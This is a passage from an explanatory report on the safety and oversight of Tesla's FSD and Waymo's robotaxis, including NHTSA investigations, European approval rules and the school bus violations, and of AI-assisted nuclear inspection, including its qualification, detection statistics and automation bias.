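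According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The term appears to mean working from the camera sensor's raw readings, which can preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. Even if this works as described, it would help less with fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for the test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

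Tesla's broadest defence is its safety record. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports the company's claim and the senators' demand for evidence. Any such figure describes FSD and a supervising driver together, so it cannot show how well the software would perform alone or how often the driver had to correct it. A fair comparison would also need human drivers on similar roads, in similar weather and in cars of similar age. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but calculating crash rates also requires crash data, and Tesla's has gaps.

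### How supervision changes with practice

Drivers tend to supervise less closely as they get used to a system. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo that could keep itself in the centre of its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten drivers is a small group, but each was compared with themselves, so differences between careful and careless people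 cannot explain the change.

In 2024 Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the same institute reported a similar trial with 14 people who were new to Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system. Over about 12,000 miles using it, the drivers triggered about 3,900 attention reminders. They usually responded within a few seconds, and they got better at responding before the reminders escalated. But as they learned how the reminders worked, they also spent longer looking away and doing other things, so they had learned to satisfy the monitoring system without paying more attention.

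Neither trial tested whether drivers could take over in time when the cameras failed. Evidence from ordinary driving suggests that even short lapses in attention matter. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, cites a 2006 study in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. It also cites a 2019 Dutch Safety Board investigation that found that drivers overestimate, misunderstand and misuse assistance systems.

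### What Europe requires

European regulators approve a system before manufacturers can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks them afterwards. The main European rules for supervised driving are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). According to its introduction, over-reliance results from good performance: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it and to watch less closely.

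The regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver, by checking for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. The car must give a disengaged driver distinct warnings, and must stop if the driver does not respond. According to the regulation, such monitoring cannot directly detect a person who is facing the road but thinking about something else. Manufacturers must also provide information about the system's limits, although the regulation also states that it cannot guarantee drivers will read or understand it. They should avoid marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

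Under the regulation, the system "shall be capable of detecting" failures such as a blocked sensor, but it only "shall aim to" detect when the car has crossed a system boundary, one of the limits within which the manufacturer designed it to help. The regulation uses "aim to" for duties that a system may not always be able to fulfil. Mud on a lens clearly falls under the stricter duty, while fog and low sun would more naturally count as boundaries.

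When the system identifies that the car has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a controllable way. If it recognises that the car is approaching one, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". The clause does not specify a number of seconds, but the regulation also requires the design to allow for the driver's reaction time. Manufacturers must document any boundary that the system cannot detect and convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe. In effect, European rules require manufacturers to answer several of NHTSA's questions before the car goes on sale.

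Stopping can also be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 with a driver assistance system engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted the crash narratives as confidential, so it is unclear why the cars stopped or whether a fallback was involved.

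### The Dutch approval and the European vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026, as its Finnish counterpart confirms (Traficom, 2026). The approval combined Regulation 171 with exemptions under Article 39, an EU procedure for new technology that existing rules do not cover. According to Electrek (2026), the test programme included 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios.

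RDW says the car checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel, though they need not be on it. Repeated inattention locks the driver out of the system for a time. RDW stresses that the European and American versions use different software and are not comparable. NHTSA's nine crashes are therefore not direct evidence about the European version, and Tesla cannot use Dutch results to answer NHTSA.

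After a parliamentary debate in June, RDW, the regulator, described its work in more detail in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing, including in extreme weather. Its experts also checked Tesla's statistics, which compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it. RDW had originally described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems, but this later account calls it "at least as safe". Outsiders cannot judge either version because RDW has kept its safety review confidential, which Popa says was at Tesla's request. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The emails alone do not show that RDW lowered its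 standards.

By the time of that explanation, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents", a term that RDW does not define there. Under the 3/p rule, this record rules out only rates above one incident per 8 million kilometres. That is weak evidence about fatal accidents, since even a rate 20 times the American average would be compatible with it. The record is more informative if RDW also counts minor collisions. RDW has required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, so the evidence should improve.

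In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the safety group ETSC objects that FSD appears to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171, which extend hands-off driving and allow the system to start manoeuvres itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Norway has expressed a reservation that those amendments may bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. The monitoring system requires drivers to look just as attentive when their hands are free and they have less to do, but they may take longer to intervene.

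Speed has been another concern. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far FSD may exceed the speed limit. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going 50% over the limit needs 2.25 times the distance to brake that it would need at the limit, while a car going 10% over needs 1.21 times.

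EU-wide approval needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the responsible committee would only discuss the system on 6 October. Germany's transport minister then backed fast approval, and Tesla offered to change the system's name (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 of the required 15 states (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

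## Driverless taxis: Waymo and the stopped school buses

Unlike a Tesla, a driverless taxi has no driver supervising it. If a car's software makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 in every 100, one error per million miles gets through. Without the driver, the software would have to make dangerous errors 100 times less often to match that rate. Nobody is there to act on a warning about impaired cameras either, so the car has to detect the problem and carry out its own fallback.

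Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, classes its system as level 4, which means the car must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. A passenger cannot correct the car's errors and may not notice them. Waymo therefore has to judge whether its software is reliable enough to release. NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall afterwards, and the public decides whether to ride in the cars and whether to tolerate them on the street.

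### Cars that stopped and then drove on

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

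By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 cases. Good Morning America reports that cameras on the buses recorded them. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. It also mentions six violations in Atlanta. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at times when children usually travel, and NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked the company whether it would comply, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

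Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why cars that had detected a school bus sometimes drove on. Waymo's software includes a feature that moves a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. The feature was older and had not caused this dangerous behaviour until the prediction software changed.

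Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that it owned and had already fixed. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

### After the fix

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and both stop arms were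 out. The car drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

Waymo calls this service remote assistance. The worker supplies information about a difficult or unusual scene but does not drive the car. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely and that an independent audit found the service follows industry best practice. Neither claim shows how often workers give wrong answers. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly and asked for help, but the worker's response made the outcome worse.

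A wrong "yes" in that exchange only holds up traffic until someone corrects it or the bus leaves, but a wrong "no" sends a car past children. A more cautious system could accept a single "yes" but require two workers to agree on a "no". If each worker wrongly answered "no" once in 200 times, and their errors were independent, both would do so only once in 40,000 times. The real improvement would be smaller, because both workers would be looking at the same images.

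The January incident also had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report, so the software fix could have worked exactly as Waymo described and still not have prevented it. NHTSA now wants to find out, among other things, whether other incidents after the fix had similar causes.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes the filing. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but withholds the total number of incidents as confidential. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

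Incidents can become less frequent after a fix even if most of them happen after it. Suppose there were 20 in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Then 60% came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from ten to three. To calculate how much the fix helped, NHTSA would need the date of each incident and the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. Any violations after the fix still mean that it did not solve the wider problem.

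Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has "received no citations since March". That is some evidence of progress, but the period includes the summer holidays. Also, not every violation leads to a citation, and the first incident that Waymo traced to the defect did not.

### What the crash comparison measures

Waymo's main evidence of safety is a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates the following differences from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

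| Type of crash | Reduction | Estimated number of crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive. It covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for all injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes its data available for others to check, and its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals.

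The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars with fewer safety features. It might be fairer to compare Waymo's cars with other new cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo did this over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims, only slightly less than the 92% reduction against all vehicles.

The comparison has more important limits. It excludes freeways, covers no cities with much snow, and uses a benchmark that does not adjust for the time of day. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, even if the car's behaviour contributed to them. Because it combines many software versions, it cannot show whether the latest is better or worse than earlier ones. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths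 separately. Its total is still below the 300 million miles without a fatal accident that the zero-failure calculation requires to show that the cars match average human drivers.

An overall average can also hide large differences between types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not affect the comparison, because it is not a crash. A collision in January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, does count under Waymo's published criteria. According to NHTSA, the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries.

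A fleet can have a good crash record while repeatedly making the same mistake. Suppose that each week a fleet drives two million miles, meets 1,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 20 of them. If one in 10,000 of these violations injures a child, it would take almost ten years on average for such an injury to happen. At Waymo's published rate, the same fleet would have about 1.3 injury crashes of all kinds each week, compared with 7.5 for human drivers. Passing the buses would add less than 0.2% to the fleet's injury crashes, and the fleet would have about a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without injuring a child this way.

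Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In the January incident in Austin, the NTSB counted five other vehicles that passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before it decided on the recall, though the recall report does not include them. If the cars pass stopped buses less often than people do, replacing human drivers could make children safer even before Waymo eliminates the fault. That would not justify leaving a known fault in place, because a software fault, unlike one driver's bad habit, can affect thousands of cars at once, and the company can correct it in all of them.

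Waymo's cars have also failed to follow other instructions that temporarily override the usual rules of the road. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In late November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The crash comparison excludes freeways, so it would not show any collisions caused by the freeway problem.

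### How Waymo decides that software is ready

To argue that its cars are safe enough, Waymo relies on a safety case rather than on the crash comparison. The top claim of the safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo breaks this claim down by type of hazard, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence before release. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates, and Waymo applies them to each new configuration of software and hardware. Crash data from the road then provide a check on those judgements.

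Some of the evidence compares the system's collision avoidance with that of a hypothetical driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results measure collision avoidance, so they are little evidence of whether a car will wait for a stopped school bus when the road ahead is clear.

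If Waymo followed its stated process, the August 2025 release passed this assessment with the school bus fault in it. A test that checked only whether a car stopped for a bus could have missed the fault, because the cars often did stop. To catch it, the test had to run until the software calculated that the car was in the way. After the fix, a safety case would need a separate claim about staying stopped, with its own evidence. To show with 95% confidence that cars wrongly pass fewer than one bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. A fleet of its size could collect that many fairly quickly, and publishing the result would answer critics more directly than a count of citations. Waymo's public account explains the process but does not give the acceptance thresholds or the test results for each release.

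### A taxi without a steering wheel

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. The next day NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the vehicle complies with federal rules, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026), an Associated Press report. Tesla had certified the vehicle's compliance itself, as American manufacturers normally do. NHTSA said it would audit the "process and technical data" behind that certification.

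The Waymo query examines how software behaves in one situation on the road, while the Cybercab audit examines whether a vehicle without the usual controls meets rules that normally require them. Tesla could pass the audit without showing that the Cybercab waits for school buses, and a car with every required control could still drive past one. Without a steering wheel, a passenger can no longer take over as a last resort in an emergency. Removing it makes less difference to people outside the car, who could never have used the controls.

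The public also depends on companies to report what goes wrong. ABC News notes that federal investigators are separately examining why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes as promptly as the rules require. Late reports can make a service look safer than it is, especially in its first months, when outsiders have little other evidence.

### What riders and other road users can know

Someone deciding whether to take a Waymo can look up its crash rate and recalls, and has good reason to expect fewer injury crashes than with an average human driver on the same city streets. Their own experience adds little, because 100 smooth rides may not include a stopped school bus. They also have no practical way to check how the current software would handle one.

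Austin's school bus cameras recorded violations independently of Waymo, so regulators could compare the district's own evidence with the company's account. A district without cameras might not know it had a problem.

A child getting off a bus has far less information for judging whether the car will wait. Children learn that traffic stops for the flashing lights, and a stationary car seems to confirm that it is safe to cross. In several of these incidents the car stopped and then drove on, so even a careful child could have taken the stop to mean that the driver was waiting.

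## Inspection robots and automated defect detection

If an inspection robot misses a crack, there may be no sign of the mistake until the part breaks, perhaps years later. By contrast, a camera on a stopped school bus can record a Waymo car passing it.

People who use an inspection robot rely on it to move without causing harm and to interpret its sensor data correctly. A robot might travel through a nuclear waste store without touching anything and still report a corroded drum as sound. Engineers usually have days or weeks to check the report, far longer than a driver has, but if it lists no defects, they do not know where to look for any the robot missed.

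### What British regulators asked for

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met robotics researchers at the University of Manchester to discuss how developers could show that an autonomous inspection robot is safe. The six deal with workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and civil aviation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes four examples from the meeting and records how the assurance case for each should differ from the case for a machine under human control.

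| Example | What the robot does | What its assurance case should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | Patrols the line with cameras and LiDAR, and reports landslips and overgrown vegetation | Staying out of areas where trains run; trespassers and theft; a high-integrity system for avoiding collisions |
| Nuclear | Photographs a room that contains radioactive material | Safety claims limited to the autonomous parts, with proven technology elsewhere; failures that the robot must handle without human help; hardware that compensates for software errors |
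| Underwater | Two robots photograph the poles of a pier and pinch them to test their condition, a job that divers do now | Sensing in both inshore and offshore water; steady performance over many repetitions; accountability for failures |
| Drone | Patrols set locations, looks for fires with thermal and depth cameras, and sprays them | Unsafe decisions as well as technical faults; safe interaction with people; cyberattacks |

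The drone differs from the other three robots because it acts on its own interpretation. If it mistakes a hot exhaust for a fire, it sprays anyone standing there. The other robots mostly report to people, who decide what to do. Even so, the nuclear group pointed out that errors in the software that maps a room and locates the robot in it could lead to missed inspections. For example, the robot might take clear photographs of the wrong drum.

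The regulators wanted developers to start the safety case early, while they could still change the design. Developers in Britain are expected to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so the case should show that they considered alternatives. It should also state their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and cover failures as well as normal operation. Tests should combine simulation with real hardware and begin in restricted areas. Developers should also show that the safety system is independent of the AI, that operators can intervene, and that the robot can recover from a malfunction. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's job.

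These points came from a discussion and do not bind any regulator. The report groups them by theme to keep the speakers anonymous, so a developer cannot tell which body made which request. It also sets no failure rates or test lengths. Some of the requests conflict in practice. For example, an operator may be able to press a stop button from outside a radioactive room but be unable to go in and fetch the robot.

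### A safety agent for a nuclear robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a prototype for the nuclear example. It is a guard of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend: complicated navigation software drives the robot, and a much simpler program can stop it. The guard enforces one rule, which is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. It works like this:

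1. The LiDAR measures distances to objects around the robot.
2. The navigation software uses these distances to locate the robot on a map, plan a route and send speed commands towards the wheels.
3. The safety agent, a separate program, receives the same distances and picks out the shortest. If it is below 5 centimetres, the agent stores the fact "too close", which its programming language calls a belief.
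4. The agent has a single plan. When it acquires the belief "too close", it sends a stop signal and then stores the belief "stopped".
5. An override program sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It normally passes speed commands on unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with a speed of zero.

The team then proved two properties. For the agent, they used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible run of a program. It confirmed the formula

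G (too close → F stopped)

where G means "at all times" and F means "at some later point". In words, whenever the agent believes that the robot is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. For the override program, a second tool proved that a simplified model of the code outputs only zero speed while a stop request is in force, and otherwise leaves commands alone.

The first proof is weaker than the rule it is meant to support. The rule uses the word "immediately", but the model checker cannot express time limits, so the proof uses "eventually". Suppose the robot brakes at 2 m/s². If it reacts at once, it can stop within 5 centimetres from speeds up to 0.45 m/s. A delay of a tenth of a second lowers that maximum speed to about 0.29 m/s, but the formula is true in both cases. The agent also stores "stopped" as soon as it sends the signal, without measuring the robot's speed,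 so the formula would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not cover sensor errors, message delays or motor faults. In the prototype, the agent also shares its LiDAR and computer with the navigation software, so neither would detect an object that the LiDAR misses, such as a clean sheet of glass. The prototype is therefore less independent than the regulators asked for, although the team intends to use separate hardware in a final version.

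In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped it so often that the researchers adjusted the route planner, and the agent still had to intervene several times. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. They do not give the number of trials, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate. Stopping can also leave the robot in a dangerous place. The researchers concede that a simple hardware cut-off could enforce the 5-centimetre rule just as well. The approach would be more useful for complex responses, such as returning to the door.

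Engineers could prove something about the agent because its rule fits on one line, but nobody can write a comparable rule for what a crack looks like in every ultrasonic recording. Anderson and Dennis (2023) report in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* that the British nuclear industry does not regard AI as a mature technology that can easily satisfy its conservative approach to safety.

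### Probability of detection

Non-destructive testing looks for flaws in a part without damaging it. In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends sound into the metal and records the echoes, and an analyst searches the recording for signs of a crack. Analysts at two American nuclear plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, overlooked flaws visible in the recorded data. Research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists long hours, a failure to compare results with earlier years and a lack of independent review among the likely causes. A later report for the NRC found that human factors now often play a larger part in missed flaws than the technology does.

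Probability of detection is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given kind and size under stated conditions. Large cracks are usually easier to find than small ones, so "90% detection" means little without the flaw size. Testers estimate this probability using test pieces that contain known flaws.

A common test of detection probability uses 29 flaws and the same zero-failure calculation used for crash-free miles, with a much less demanding target. If an inspection has a 90% chance of finding each flaw, its chance of finding all 29 is 0.9^29, or about 0.047, so finding all 29 supports a detection probability of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight flaws would be slightly too few, because 0.9^28 is about 0.052, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

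If the inspection misses one flaw, it needs 45 detections out of 46, instead of 29 out of 29, to support the same claim. A good inspection can easily fail the test, since one with a true detection probability of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 flaws. A 99% claim would require finding 299 flaws without a miss. The flaws must also be independent and representative, so 29 scans of one crack would not count. The test does not measure false calls, so a program that flagged every inch of metal would score 29 out of 29.

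Cracks often grow slowly, so repeated inspections can make up for a modest probability of detection. But, as with two perception systems in one car, repetition helps only to the extent that the misses are independent. If a method cannot detect a crack at a certain angle, repeating it will not help.

### Qualifying software that looks for cracks

In the nuclear industry, an inspection method must be qualified before a plant can depend on it. Qualification combines practical trials with a technical justification, a written argument with evidence that resembles a safety case. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European nuclear inspection network ENIQ, explains how to qualify systems that use machine learning. The latest edition of ENIQ's general method, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026),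 now lists that guidance among its recommended practices.

The process begins with a description of the flaws that the inspection must find and their minimum size. The developer trains the software and then freezes it, so that the version used in the plant is the one that passed. The guidance excludes software that keeps learning. The technical justification explains the choice of algorithm and shows that the training data include representative examples of both flaws and sound metal. It must also disclose any simulated flaws and show that the software works on examples that were not in its training data.

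A qualification body then runs a blind trial on data the developers know nothing about. It may require the software to find every flaw at or above the target size. The trial can also include smaller flaws, to see how much margin there is, and kinds of flaw that were rare in the training data.

Justifying a conventional inspection takes fewer examples because engineers can use physics to generalise from them. If an ultrasonic method can find the crack that reflects the least sound, engineers can argue that it will also find cracks that reflect more. They can't assume this of a neural network, because it may have learned to recognise a feature that the more reflective cracks lack. ENIQ therefore expects the justification for a neural network to depend more on experiments.

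In 2025 two American national laboratories published tests of automated flaw-detection software for the NRC. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, ran a commercial program called Box on recordings of welds between different metals. It found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that 37 out of 40 counted as found. The 95% range for the detection rate ran from about 81% to 99%, so the test did not establish that the program detects at least 90% of flaws. Only 44% of the program's calls were correct, which means it made roughly 47 false calls alongside the 37 true ones.

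Elen confirms in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version of the program found every flaw but also made more false calls. Finding 40 out of 40 flaws would support a detection probability of at least about 93% with 95% confidence, if all 40 were separate flaws. The team scanned the welds from both sides, so the count may include some flaws twice.

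Another test in the same project shows how badly a network can fail on unfamiliar flaws. Researchers trained it on a steel plate with four saw cuts, which are cheap and easy to make, and tested it on a pipe with three fatigue cracks. Of the 480 test examples, 128 contained a flaw. The network labelled every example as sound, so it missed all 128 but still achieved 73% accuracy. A network trained on the same plate did much better on a different pipe, which contained both saw cuts and cracks. It found 262 of 270 flawed examples with no false calls, so a developer who had tested only that pipe would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

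That result also counts against ENIQ's recommendation to watch the false call rate as an early warning that the software is receiving unfamiliar data. ENIQ reasons that most metal is sound, so there are many more chances to make a false call than to miss a flaw. This may often work, but the network that missed every crack made no false calls, so its users would have seen an unusually clean inspection.

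### The first use in a nuclear plant

The Ringhals plant in Sweden began using AI in 2025 to inspect the small openings in the lids of its reactors. Each lid has 60 to 80 of these openings, and the ultrasonic data for one lid amount to about four miles of recording. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) says that signs of a defect might take up a quarter of an inch of that. EPRI, a research institute that serves the power industry, developed the software, so it has an interest in the outcome. It describes the Ringhals project as the first use of AI at a nuclear plant to require regulatory approval.

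The plant's owner, Vattenfall, wanted the software to screen all the data before an analyst looked at them. For the Swedish qualification, the software first had to flag every flaw in a set of blind test pieces, which it did. The examiners then received the flagged areas along with the full recordings, and every examiner passed. The article gives neither the number of flaws nor the number of examiners, so readers cannot calculate a detection probability from the result.

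At the first inspection, the analysts did not trust the software and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was not missing anything, and at the second inspection they used it from the start. Whether this was trust calibration depends on how many flaws there were to find. If the lids had no cracks, even a very poor detector would have missed nothing. The blind trial is better evidence because its test pieces certainly contained flaws.

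According to EPRI (2025), each opening takes 90 minutes of concentrated work without the software and two minutes with it. For a lid with 80 openings, that cuts the total from 120 hours to less than three.

American rules already require inspectors, procedures and equipment to be proven on test pieces (EPRI Journal, 2026), but the arrangements for AI are less settled. The agenda for a January meeting between the NRC and industry included talks on human factors and on developing a qualification protocol for AI (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2026). In June, PNNL, one of the two laboratories that tested Box, was still evaluating a screening tool (PNNL, 2026). The American Society for Nondestructive Testing also has a proposed standard (ASNT, *AI Adoption Can Strengthen NDT Engineering Discipline*).

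### Does a reviewer catch what the software misses?

Developers often reassure people that a qualified inspector makes the final decision, but whether the inspector can catch a crack the software missed depends on how the inspector and the software share the work. ENIQ distinguishes four arrangements, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose that, of 1,000 cracks, the software flags 950 and an inspector working alone would find 900. The inspector wrongly dismisses 2% of the cracks that the software flags. When the alerts are visible, the inspector searches the unflagged areas less carefully and finds only 30% of the cracks there.

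| Arrangement | Cracks found |
|---|---|
| Analyst and software each check all the data separately, and engineers follow up every call by either | 995 |
| Analyst checks all the data with the software's alerts visible | 946 |
| Analyst checks only the flagged areas | 931 |
| Software works alone | 950 |

The first figure assumes that the analyst and the software miss cracks independently, so only five of the 1,000 cracks are missed by both. Achieving it also requires engineers to follow up all the false calls. In the third arrangement, the analyst can remove false calls but cannot find cracks the software missed. EPRI describes its assisted analysis in similar terms, with the inspector making the final decision on what the software has flagged. In EPRI's field trials, the software flagged about 3% of the data, and the savings come from not reading the other 97%.

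The second arrangement gives the analyst a chance to find cracks the software missed, but the analyst may still overlook them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people using conventional automation, in aviation for example, overlook problems that the system fails to flag. ENIQ requires qualification even when the software only provides a second opinion, because its results could influence the analyst.

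Visual search experiments show how strong that influence can be. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people looked for targets while wearing a headset that gave automated cues. Correct cues outnumbered wrong ones six to one. When an arrow or a small map pointed to the wrong place, participants gave the wrong answer about 92% of the time, mostly because they followed the cue. With an icon that gave no location, the error rate was 60%, and the paper attributes about half of those errors to automation bias. Participants seem to have examined the object more carefully when the cue had not led them straight to it.

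*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) used a task closer to inspection, in which people looked for faulty chocolate bars with the help of software. Highlighting the fault on the image helped. When the highlights marked an intact area, people searched the rest of the image less and looked at the real fault less often.

Neither experiment involved weld inspectors, who have years of training and may have to answer for a missed crack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and accountability, so the 92% figure should not be applied to a nuclear plant. The Ringhals qualification did involve professional examiners, but they could begin only after the software had found every flaw, so their success does not show that they would have found a crack it missed.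 Researchers could test this by removing the software's flags from some known cracks and comparing how many of them analysts find with and without the software running.

These problems don't justify plants going back to having tired people read four miles of data. In the invented example, even an analyst who checks only flagged areas finds 931 cracks, while an analyst working alone finds 900. But the improvement comes from the software's detection rate. If that rate falls for an unfamiliar kind of crack, the reviewer does little to stop the total from falling too.

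Official guidance differs on how responsibility is divided between inspectors and software. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, says qualified people remain responsible for an inspection's outcome. ENIQ says that when analysts read only the flagged areas, the software takes over responsibility for the rest. An inspector can be accountable for the whole report, as Lloyd's Register wants, but their signature does not mean anyone has looked at the unflagged data.

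## Disaster response: evacuation robots and drone damage maps

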